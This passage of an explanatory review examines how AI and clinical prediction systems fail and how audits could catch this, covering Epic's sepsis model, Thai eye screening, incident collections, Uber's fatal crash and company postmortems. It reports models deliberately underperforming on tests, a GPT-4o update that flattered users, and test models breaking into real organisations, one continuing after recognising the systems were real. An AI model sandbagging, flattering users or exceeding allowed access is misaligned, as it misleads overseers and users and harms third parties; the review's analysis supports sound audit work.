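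Advocates of internal evidence often have a different task in mind. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, object that prompts, test scores and logs give only an outside view of an agent, and that logs arrive after it has acted. They train probes on the activations of two open models to monitor decisions about using tools. Behavioural tests can also miss a fault that no test case triggers or that the model conceals. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an exercise by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

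Both sides can be right, because an auditor can investigate a suspicion before acting on it. If a tool produces nine false leads for every real fault, an auditor can test all ten on the model and discard nine. A nurse with one patient and one explanation cannot do this. The two sides also have different faults in mind, and only some faults are within reach of a single-model explanation even in principle:

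| Location of the fault | Example | What an explanation of one model could show |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the model | It relies on a hospital's tag in an X-ray | The fault itself, if the reader knows that the tag should not matter |
| At its inputs | Creatinine arrives in the wrong unit | The effect of the value, but not that the value is wrong |
| After its output | Instructions describe a risk of 0.30 as "low" | Nothing, because the risk score is correct |
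| Between versions | Retraining causes a negative flip | Why the new version is wrong, but not that the old one was right |
| In use | Nurses read only the top line of a summary | Nothing about what the nurses read |

Readers may need outside knowledge to recognize even a fault inside the model. Smart and Kasirzadeh describe an algorithm that predicts which patients will return to hospital and underestimates the risk for one racial group. An explanation might correctly identify past healthcare costs as an important input. But readers would have to learn elsewhere that the group's costs were low because many of its members could not afford care.

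An auditor can look for changes between two versions of a model by comparing their internals. Sheshadri and colleagues report that Minder and colleagues (2025) had an automated agent compare a model's activations before and after further training. The agent identified what the training was about significantly more accurately than methods that only prompted the model. The hospital could run this comparison each time it retrains its risk score, but it would still need its regression suite to find the negative flips.

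## Field studies and collections of incidents

Researchers who plant faults in a system can count how often people find them, but nobody has a list of the faults that occur in ordinary use. Researchers can either measure how well a deployed system works over many cases or collect reports of failures that somebody noticed. Hospitals are good places to measure performance because their records usually show what later happened to each patient.

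### A sepsis model at hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015 (Healthcare Innovation, *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*). Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, and some reported success (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*).

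In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test covering 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at their hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. Clinicians had given timely antibiotics to most of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged. The other 183, or 7% of all patients with sepsis, were those an alert could have helped most.

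Researchers often summarise such a model by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

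### The definition of sepsis and the mix of patients

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, blamed the way Epic had defined the outcome. Epic used billing codes to decide which past patients had sepsis, although hospitals and departments bill differently. It also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way predicts when clinicians will recognise sepsis, but a hospital needs a warning before they do. The Michigan researchers therefore discarded scores the model produced after a clinician had intervened.

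Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study of its sepsis model. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not mistaken and that the two sides disagreed about the definition and timing of sepsis. By this account, the model met the requirement that Epic had tested, but that requirement was wrong for the hospital.

Differences in patients may also explain the model's poor performance. In a later comparison of hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several health conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The training data were also at least three years old when the Michigan test began, so medical practice may have changed by then.

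Later studies show that the model's measured performance depends on both the patients and the definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, applied one definition at four US health systems. The original model's AUROC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so differences in definition cannot explain that range. They also cite several other validations with poor results, including *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), which tested the model in two county emergency departments.

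Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did the reverse. They scored a newer version of the model on the same 198,494 encounters at one health system against three definitions of sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.94 under a definition based on US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under one common in research, and 0.85 under one designed for public-health surveillance. Neither study shows how much of the original gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from each cause.

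Even within one hospital group and under one definition of sepsis, the AUROC depends on which patients the researchers include. Under the research definition, it was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of these patients had sepsis. If the model gives most of them low scores, including them raises the overall AUROC, even though the model is no better at distinguishing ward patients who have sepsis from those who don't.

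### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at the four health systems, all of which had done so. It did better than the original at every site, but its performance still varied widely between sites. The table shows results at the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each site.

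| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count has not come back, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a result. If these patients count as missed, the threshold that caught 60% of cases at Michigan caught about 42% (0.6 × 0.7). The model's context therefore includes how fast the laboratory returns blood counts.

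The alerts themselves may have influenced the results. The study's definition of sepsis requires clinicians to have ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt them to do so, which could help make the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch to the new version, so a large effect is less likely. They did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

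The method of counting can change the result even more than the hospital can. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston, without adjusting it to local patients. They first used the common method of taking one score per stay: the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who had it, and the highest of the whole stay for the others. This gave an AUROC of 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one.

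Because a nurse does not know in advance which eight hours will matter, Tuttle and colleagues also went through each stay hour by hour. At each hour, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for a while after each one to avoid overloading staff. This change is made outside the model, but it can remove most of the model's value. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to guessing. They suggest that early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis had silenced the alerts that would have mattered.

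The figure of 0.62 may not apply elsewhere. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, though they used locally adjusted models and calculated the figure differently. Even so, staff would have had to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one such case.

An auditor also has to ask which version a hospital runs. In August 2025, Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

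### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Large sets of records can show that a system performs badly without showing what staff experience when they use it. To study this experience, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). Google's system checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. It had matched specialists in earlier tests on stored images. Patients at the clinics had previously waited weeks for a specialist to read their photographs.

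The system did not grade photographs that were too dark or blurred. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%). Many clinics had no room that staff could darken, so patients' pupils stayed small and the photographs came out badly. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere, so someone with healthy eyes could face a long journey. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images they thought they could read themselves.

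Slow internet connections also caused delays. Uploading an image could take more than a minute while other patients queued. When the connection at one clinic failed for two hours, staff screened about 100 people that day instead of 200.

Accuracy measured on stored images did not reflect any of these problems. Suppose a model detects 90% of diseased eyes in good photographs, and 21% of photographs are unusable, whether or not the eye is diseased. The system will then detect only about 71% of diseased eyes from the first photograph (0.79 × 0.9). Patients whose photographs are unusable need a second photograph or a specialist.

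Rejecting a poor image is safer than guessing, and it makes the failure visible. Nurses in Thailand knew at once that they had no result, whereas a doctor who receives no sepsis alert cannot tell whether the patient is healthy or the system missed a case. The fieldwork was good for finding causes such as lighting, but it did not measure how many patients had lost or kept their sight because of the system.

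### Severe incidents and user reports

Collections of incidents cover more systems than a field study can, but they contain only failures that somebody noticed and recorded. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines a Microsoft service that runs language models and other models for customers. It covers all 156 incidents that the company rated at either of two high severity levels between April and June 2025.

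The study attributed 60% of the incidents to the inference engine, the software that loads a model's weights and runs requests through it. Infrastructure such as faulty computers accounted for 20%, model configuration for 16%, and operations such as alerting for 4%. Automatic monitoring detected 74% of the incidents before a customer reported them. Nearly half needed no action beyond monitoring.

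Some of the failures arose between parts that were working. For example, the front end sometimes reported a timeout on a long request that the server behind it later completed. In another case, speech models under heavy load occasionally produced malformed output that the next program could not read.

The shares depend on how the researchers defined the categories. Ranganathan and colleagues counted running out of computing resources as an engine failure, and it made up 29% of that category, or about 27 incidents. Counting it as infrastructure would have lowered the engine's share from 60% to 43% and raised infrastructure's from 20% to 37%. When an incident had several causes, they chose the one mentioned first in the written summary. Engineers agreed well on the labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 on a sample of 31, but this only shows that they applied the same rules consistently.

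People who run open models themselves report a different mix of problems. Yu, Wang and colleagues studied 705 user-reported failures of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing?* (2026). Paul and Nandy cite their finding that 45.7% came from the environment and infrastructure, not defects in the model. This figure cannot be compared directly with Microsoft's, because Microsoft's engineers maintain the infrastructure for their customers, while users of open models often have to set it up themselves.

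Both collections suggest that the software and machines around a model cause many of the failures that people report. Only about five of Microsoft's 156 incidents were labeled as invalid output, but neither collection shows that models rarely give wrong answers. Customers notice when a request times out, but they may never report a wrong answer that seems plausible.

### Failures that report success

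In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) focus on gateways, which pass requests from an application to several model suppliers. They sort failures by origin and by whether ordinary monitoring would detect them. The catalogue has only five entries, two from their own tests and three from bug reports about one gateway, LiteLLM. Three failures caused errors or blocked requests, and two were silent.

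One failure in Pandey and Singh's own test software was silent because every request still returned the code for success. Requests from different conversations updated the same stored history, so one could overwrite another's changes during the wait for a model's reply. A measure of how well the system kept its context fell from nearly perfect with five simultaneous conversations to about 28% with 100, and models received fragments of other people's conversations.

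The other silent failure affected agents that called two tools at once. LiteLLM numbered both calls 0, so the agent's software joined their instructions into one unreadable text and saved it. The error appeared only on the next turn of the conversation, where it looked like a network problem. A developer found the cause by reading the raw data.

Pandey and Singh found no case of a model's own behaviour getting worse that met their standard of evidence, which required a known mechanism that they could explain at the level of the system. They treat the absence of cases as a finding about how hard such failures are to document. Gradual changes in a model's answers rarely have such a mechanism, so the absence does not show how often models get worse.

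### 150 incidents in systems with several components

Paul and Nandy based the planted faults described earlier on real incidents in systems with several AI components. They gathered 150 incidents, 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from anonymous companies. Each incident involved at least two interacting components, had a documented cause, and had either affected users or alerted an on-call engineer.

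| Where the failure began | Incidents | Most common type |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | Outdated or mismatched search index |
| Text generation | 31 | Invented content after poor retrieval |
| Tools | 29 | One slow tool delaying everything else |
| Orchestration (control of the steps) | 28 | Endless retries |
| Integration (data passing between parts) | 24 | Wrong conversion of a value |

The paper classed 51% of the incidents as silent. People took 4.2 days on average to detect a silent failure, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. In one example, a company's search index used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that software can find similar texts. A scheduled job rebuilt the index with a newer embedding model, but the part that handled users' questions kept using the old one. Average similarity between questions and documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41,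 but the retriever still returned the usual number of documents. The language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant text for nine days, until a user complained.

The hospital's retriever could fail in the same way if its index and the question were embedded with different versions of the model. No test of either version would reveal the mismatch, since both work correctly on their own. Recording the embedding model's version with both the index and the question would make the mismatch easy to detect.

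Paul and Nandy used their 23 planted faults to test defences, running each fault 100 times with and without each defence.

| Defence | How it works | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Cuts off a component after repeated failures and sends a fallback reply | Failures reach 0.4 further components on average instead of 3.8 |
| Quality gate | Checks relevance and factual consistency between components | Catches 73% of silent faults |
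| Isolation | Gives each component its own memory and request limits | Affects 28% of simultaneous requests instead of 78% |
| Meaning check | Tests whether a value or answer makes sense | Catches 81% of errors that have a valid format |
| Typed interface | Enforces the agreed type of data at each boundary | Prevents 92% of integration failures |

These defences address different faults. In the creatinine example, a typed interface that required a number would have accepted 88.4 µmol/L as 88.4 mg/dL. A check that the value was medically plausible could have rejected it. But a quality gate needs a threshold, and one that is too strict will block good answers. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the gates, so an auditor can't tell how many good answers they blocked to reach the 73%. The gates added a median of 120 milliseconds to each request.

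Systems with three or more of these defences recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with only basic monitoring. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that this is a weak baseline, because many teams already retry failed requests after increasing delays. They tested only one design, with two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. They drew the faults and the defences from the same collection, so the results are weak evidence about faults missing from it. The recovery times are also much shorter than in real silent failures, where detection alone took days.

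Some details of the collection are doubtful. Paul and Nandy describe an incident in which passing the number 0.85 between two programs changed it to 0.85000000000000001, so a test for equality failed and the system dropped 23% of its results. This cannot happen as printed in standard double precision, which both of the languages they name use for such numbers. Double-precision values near 0.85 are about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, and the two printed numbers differ by only 10⁻¹⁷, so a computer stores them as the same value. A similar fault is possible if one program uses single precision, which would turn 0.85 into about 0.85000002. Paul and Nandy may have misdescribed a real incident, but readers cannot check.

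The figures for the categories are also inconsistent. Besides the silent failures, Paul and Nandy report that 22% of incidents involved outputs with a valid format but a wrong meaning, which health checks could not detect. By their own definition, these incidents should all count as silent too, so at least 22% of incidents should fall into both categories. Yet they state that only 11% showed more than one of the patterns they counted, which also included failures that grew as they spread. The 51% figure is therefore uncertain even for these 150 incidents.

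The 53 company incidents came from a few organisations, and the public ones mostly concerned two projects, LangChain and LlamaIndex. The collection is good evidence that silent failures between components happen and can last for days, but weak evidence of how common each kind is.

### Why collections give no failure rates

The collections differ mainly in who had to notice a failure before it could be included:

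| Collection | Who noticed the failures | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Ranganathan and colleagues, 156 incidents | One supplier's monitoring and customers | 60% from the inference engine |
| Yu, Wang and colleagues, 705 failures | Users of open models | 45.7% from environment and infrastructure |
| Pandey and Singh, 5 entries | Gateway users and the researchers themselves | 2 of 5 silent |
| Paul and Nandy, 150 incidents | Open-source users and a few companies | 51% silent |

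A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail, and none of these results includes the number of opportunities. Microsoft's 156 incidents would be a much higher failure rate for a service with a million requests than for one with a trillion. Collecting more incidents does not solve this problem. Paul and Nandy mention a collection of 9,705 incidents from media reports, but it would still lack the number of times the same systems worked.

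The shares within a collection can mislead too. Suppose people record a share *a* of all silent failures and a share *b* of all others. If 51% of the recorded failures are silent, the true share is

(0.51/*a*) / (0.51/*a* + 0.49/*b*)

If people record a tenth of silent failures and half of other failures, the true share of silent failures is 84%. But engineers may not bother to write up a crash that they fixed in 12 minutes. If they record a tenth of crashes and half of silent failures, the true share is 17%. The collection contains no information about either of these recording rates.

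Pandey and Singh argue that bug trackers contain too few silent failures because monitoring tools look for crashes and errors. This is plausible, and certainly true of failures that nobody ever notices. Omitting those failures also makes the average time to detection too low. Suppose people find ten silent failures after 4.2 days on average, while an eleventh has run unnoticed for 200 days. The reported average is 4.2 days, but including the eleventh would raise it to at least 22 days.

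The same caution applies to Microsoft's figure that monitoring detected 74% of severe incidents. The other 26% were recorded because somebody noticed them. If any severe incidents went unnoticed, monitoring detected less than 74% of the total.

To estimate how many failures go unnoticed, a hospital would need to check a random sample of cases that raised no alarm. The Michigan researchers instead examined all stays, including the 31,484 without an alert, and found 1,709 missed cases, most of which would never have appeared in a collection of incident reports.

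### What teams record about context

Whether a team can detect and explain a silent failure depends on what it records. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven group discussions with 37 people who build or run machine-learning systems in banking, finance, industry and online retail. The researchers asked how past incidents had been discovered and how the teams had found the causes, then listed the information that each team systematically recorded.

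| Information | Discussions that mentioned it, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Statistics on predictions | 6 |
| Statistics on the inputs that reach the model | 5 |
| Statistics on actions taken after predictions | 4 |
| Outcomes, such as how many customers bought something | 4 |
| Outside factors that split the data, such as device type | 3 |
| Expected ranges for inputs | 2 |
| A map of how data sets depend on one another | 2 |
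| A description of the model | 1 |
| A description of the rule that turns predictions into actions | 1 |

Most of the teams tracked the model's inputs and outputs, but few mentioned the information needed to trace a fault through the rest of the system. The counts may be too low, because the researchers deliberately did not read out a list of possible information, and a team might have kept a map of its data without thinking to mention it. None of the organisations was a hospital, and most described their monitoring as being at an early or intermediate stage.

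Recorded outcomes do not always show whether a model works. Participants found it hard to attribute a small change in sales to a new model when the rest of the business was also changing. In some systems, acting on a prediction hides what would have happened otherwise. When a correct warning leads to treatment, for example, no one can observe how the patient would have fared untreated.

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies that use information about a model's surroundings to monitor it, and concludes that most monitoring research still covers only the model's inputs, predictions and true outcomes. In one example, a model predicts which customers of a website will leave, and a sudden drop in visits from younger people sets off an alarm. If the site is running a campaign for older shoppers, the engineers can wait. If a competitor has started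 a sale, the model needs retraining. If a change in the data format has corrupted the visit counts, the engineers need to repair the pipeline.

The same numbers set off the alarm in all three cases, so engineers need the marketing calendar, news of competitors and the data pipeline's error logs to tell the cases apart. Leest and colleagues report that such knowledge is often kept in chat messages and personal notes, where the next engineer may not find it.

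Hospitals that use sepsis alerts need similar records. The alert threshold and the length of time staff can mute an alert are part of the rule that turns predictions into actions. Only one of the seven discussion groups mentioned recording this rule. If a hospital extends the muting period from two hours to eight without recording the change, its logs will show the same model and similar scores while nurses receive fewer warnings.

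## Investigations of individual failures

Collections of incidents reduce each failure to a few categories, but an investigator who studies a single failure can reconstruct what each part of the system received, what it did and when. Such reconstructions exist for a test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, a chatbot update that flattered its users in 2025, three overlapping faults in a language-model service later that year, and tests in which language models reached real organisations in 2026. A government agency investigated the first case, while the accounts of the other three come mainly from the companies responsible.

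### A test car in Arizona

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. The software classified each object the sensors detected, predicted its path and planned the car's movements to avoid it. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data, its camera footage and the operator's phone records.

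The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the typical behaviour of its class. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the earlier positions. Calculating a velocity takes at least two positions, so after most changes the software treated the woman as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
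| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software identified the danger 4.4 seconds after it first detected her. Keeping her earlier positions might not have prevented this delay. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had some history of her positions but still predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It could predict that someone would cross there only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

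When Uber's software recognised the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because false alarms could make the car brake violently. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision without decelerating faster than 7 m/s² or increasing its deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. This was no longer possible, so the software planned a gentle slowdown and sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

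The pause probably mattered less than the late recognition. The car was travelling at 43 mph 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 metres from the point of collision. Uber limited how quickly braking could increase, so it took 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. A rough calculation gives an impact speed of 35 mph even without the pause, or about 23 mph with the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash.

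The Volvo's own emergency braking could respond to pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and found that its system would have avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about the system's maximum speed for responding to pedestrians. Independent track tests nevertheless supported the view that the system could have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

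That left the operator to prevent the crash, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and up about 1 second before it. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet had made the recording simpler. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the video unless someone had reported a violation, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's.

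The software reported no fault during the trip. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the company trained operators to expect people to cross away from crosswalks. But with the Volvo's own automatic braking switched off, nothing would stop the car if the software misclassified such a person while the operator was looking away. An auditor could have exposed this problem by asking what would happen in that case.

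### An update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was more sycophantic, meaning it more often told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

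OpenAI trains such updates partly by rating the model's answers with several reward signals and making highly rated answers more likely. In a simple version, an answer's total rating is

R = Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ

where *r*ᵢ is the rating from signal *i* and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that signal. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to how the model used fresher data and memory, which carries information about a user from one conversation to another. Each change had looked beneficial separately. In OpenAI's early assessment, the combination may have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

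Several changes can together cause a failure that none of them causes alone. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that the main signal rates an honest answer 0.30 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.12 in favour of flattery. The honest answer still leads by 0.18 with one change and by 0.06 with two, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.06. An engineer who tested the changes only one at a time or in pairs would miss the failure.

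OpenAI did test the combined version before launch, but the tests did not measure the problem:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good, but no test for sycophancy |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Mostly about direct harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off |

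The trial could not easily reveal a flaw in the training, because both relied on user ratings. Someone who enjoys flattery may press thumbs-up during both. OpenAI had to weigh the favourable results against the testers' vague doubts, and it launched the update.

The rollout ended on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI discovered the problem quickly because a very large number of people were using the new version and could see its tone.

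OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no test for it. An auditor could have found this gap by checking, for each behaviour the guidelines discourage, which test would block the release of a model that showed it. After the failure, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block launches over behaviour problems even when the numerical results looked good.

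### Three overlapping faults in one service

The machines that run a model can also make its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that affected Claude models in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, including Google's TPU chips, and offers it through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and its own service. A router sends each request to a server, where software repeatedly calculates probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) and selects one.

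| Fault | Began | First fix | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The router sent some requests to servers configured for very long texts | 5 August | 4 September | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Some TPU servers had a wrong setting | 25 August | 2 September | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code |
| New code for selecting tokens triggered a bug in a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions | 25 or 26 August | 4 September | The most probable token was sometimes missing |

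The routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI, so customers of the three services could have experienced the same model very differently.

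About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A small share of misrouted requests can affect many users. If each request has an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 45 has about a 30% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.992⁴⁵). The errors were not independent, however, because the router tended to send a user's later messages to the same server. As a result, some users got a long series of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

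The compiler bug had a longer history. Claude's software calculates probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler converted some of the calculations to a more precise 32-bit format. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.4004 and 0.4010, for example, round to the same value in the 16-bit format, but the second is larger in the 32-bit format. Two steps that should agree on the most probable token can then disagree, and the software may drop that token altogether. Anthropic noticed such a fault in December 2024 and added a workaround.

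In August 2025, engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on how many requests the server processed together, how the model was configured, and which operations ran before or after it. The bug also depended on whether debugging tools were on, so an investigator who turned on extra logging to find it could have made it disappear.

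Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports apart from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback.

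The company's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A fault that affects a small share of requests is also hard to detect in noisy results. If the wrong server lowers accuracy from 80% to 40% and receives 0.8% of requests, overall accuracy falls by only 0.32 points. A test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points, too large to reveal that drop. Even with a known baseline, making the drop twice the standard error would take about 62,500 questions. If 16% of requests are misrouted, accuracy falls by 6.4 points, which a test of 1,000 questions would easily detect, provided that its requests passed through the faulty router.

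An audit here should check whether the same test requests get equally good answers through every route that real requests can take. Comparing groups of servers would be far more sensitive than averaging over all of them. In the example, the wrong servers score 40 points lower, and sending 100 questions to each group would reveal the difference. Anthropic later said it would run its evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users.

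### Tests connected to the real internet

Test environments can also be misconfigured. To measure whether their models could carry out cyberattacks, AI companies have them attack fictional targets in a practice network that should be sealed off from the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that some of its practice networks were connected to the internet. The models were told in their prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left access open. In 6 of 141,006 test runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, three in total.

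The prompt therefore gave the models false information about their context, and the same action can be legitimate in a practice network and harmful outside it. The prompt also set no limits on which systems the models could search. But the false information does not explain everything, because the models also encountered signs that the systems were real:

| Model | Response to signs that the systems were real |
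|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised that they were real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Considered the possibility, then concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| A later research model | Concluded that they were real, and stopped |

Anthropic cautions against reading too much into this comparison, since each model had a different task and the incidents were not a controlled experiment.

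Several checks could have caught the problem, but nobody verified all the possible connections before the tests began or monitored the tests as they ran, and neither company reviewed the records thoroughly enough to notice. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards it applies to released models, to measure what the models could do without them. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, two of the affected organisations said they had not detected the activity either.

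The earliest of these incidents dated from April 2026, but Anthropic looked for them only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic began its review and stopped its cyber tests on 23 July, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. Most of the delay in finding them therefore came before anyone had a reason to look.

An auditor would not have needed a language model, or any knowledge of its reasoning, to check whether the network matched the prompt's description. An ordinary program inside the practice network could have tried to open a public web page and raised an alarm if it succeeded. As with the creatinine result in the wrong unit, the fault was a mismatch between two records that nobody had compared.

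### What recurs

Each of the four failures happened after someone removed or weakened a protection. Uber switched off the Volvo's braking and took the second person out of the car. OpenAI judged that the changes in its update together weakened the reward signal that had restrained flattery. Anthropic's engineers removed a workaround that was hiding a bug. In the cyber tests, Anthropic ran models without their usual safeguards because it relied on the network being closed. Each decision had a reasonable motive, and the people who made it either expected another protection to be enough or did not know what the old one was doing.

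Auditors can look for this pattern by checking what else each removed safeguard was protecting against. For example, engineers could have tested the new token-selection code with and without the old workaround, though the test would have revealed the bug only with the numbers of requests and model configurations that triggered it.

Somebody also had relevant information before the company acted on it:

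| Case | Information | Where it was |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Pedestrians cross away from crosswalks | Operators' experience and training |
| OpenAI | The new version felt slightly off | Comments from expert testers |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Answers had become worse | Users' complaints |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Some tests had reached real systems | Stored test records |

The information came in different forms, and only some of it could have been shown on a monitoring dashboard. Uber's trainers knew about a context that the path-prediction software did not handle properly. The testers' remarks were too vague to set a threshold for, and the complaints about Claude did not identify a faulty component.

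Like the collections of incidents, these four cases leave out systems that operated without harm, so they suggest what an audit should examine but not how much each practice raises the risk of failure.

### What hindsight distorts

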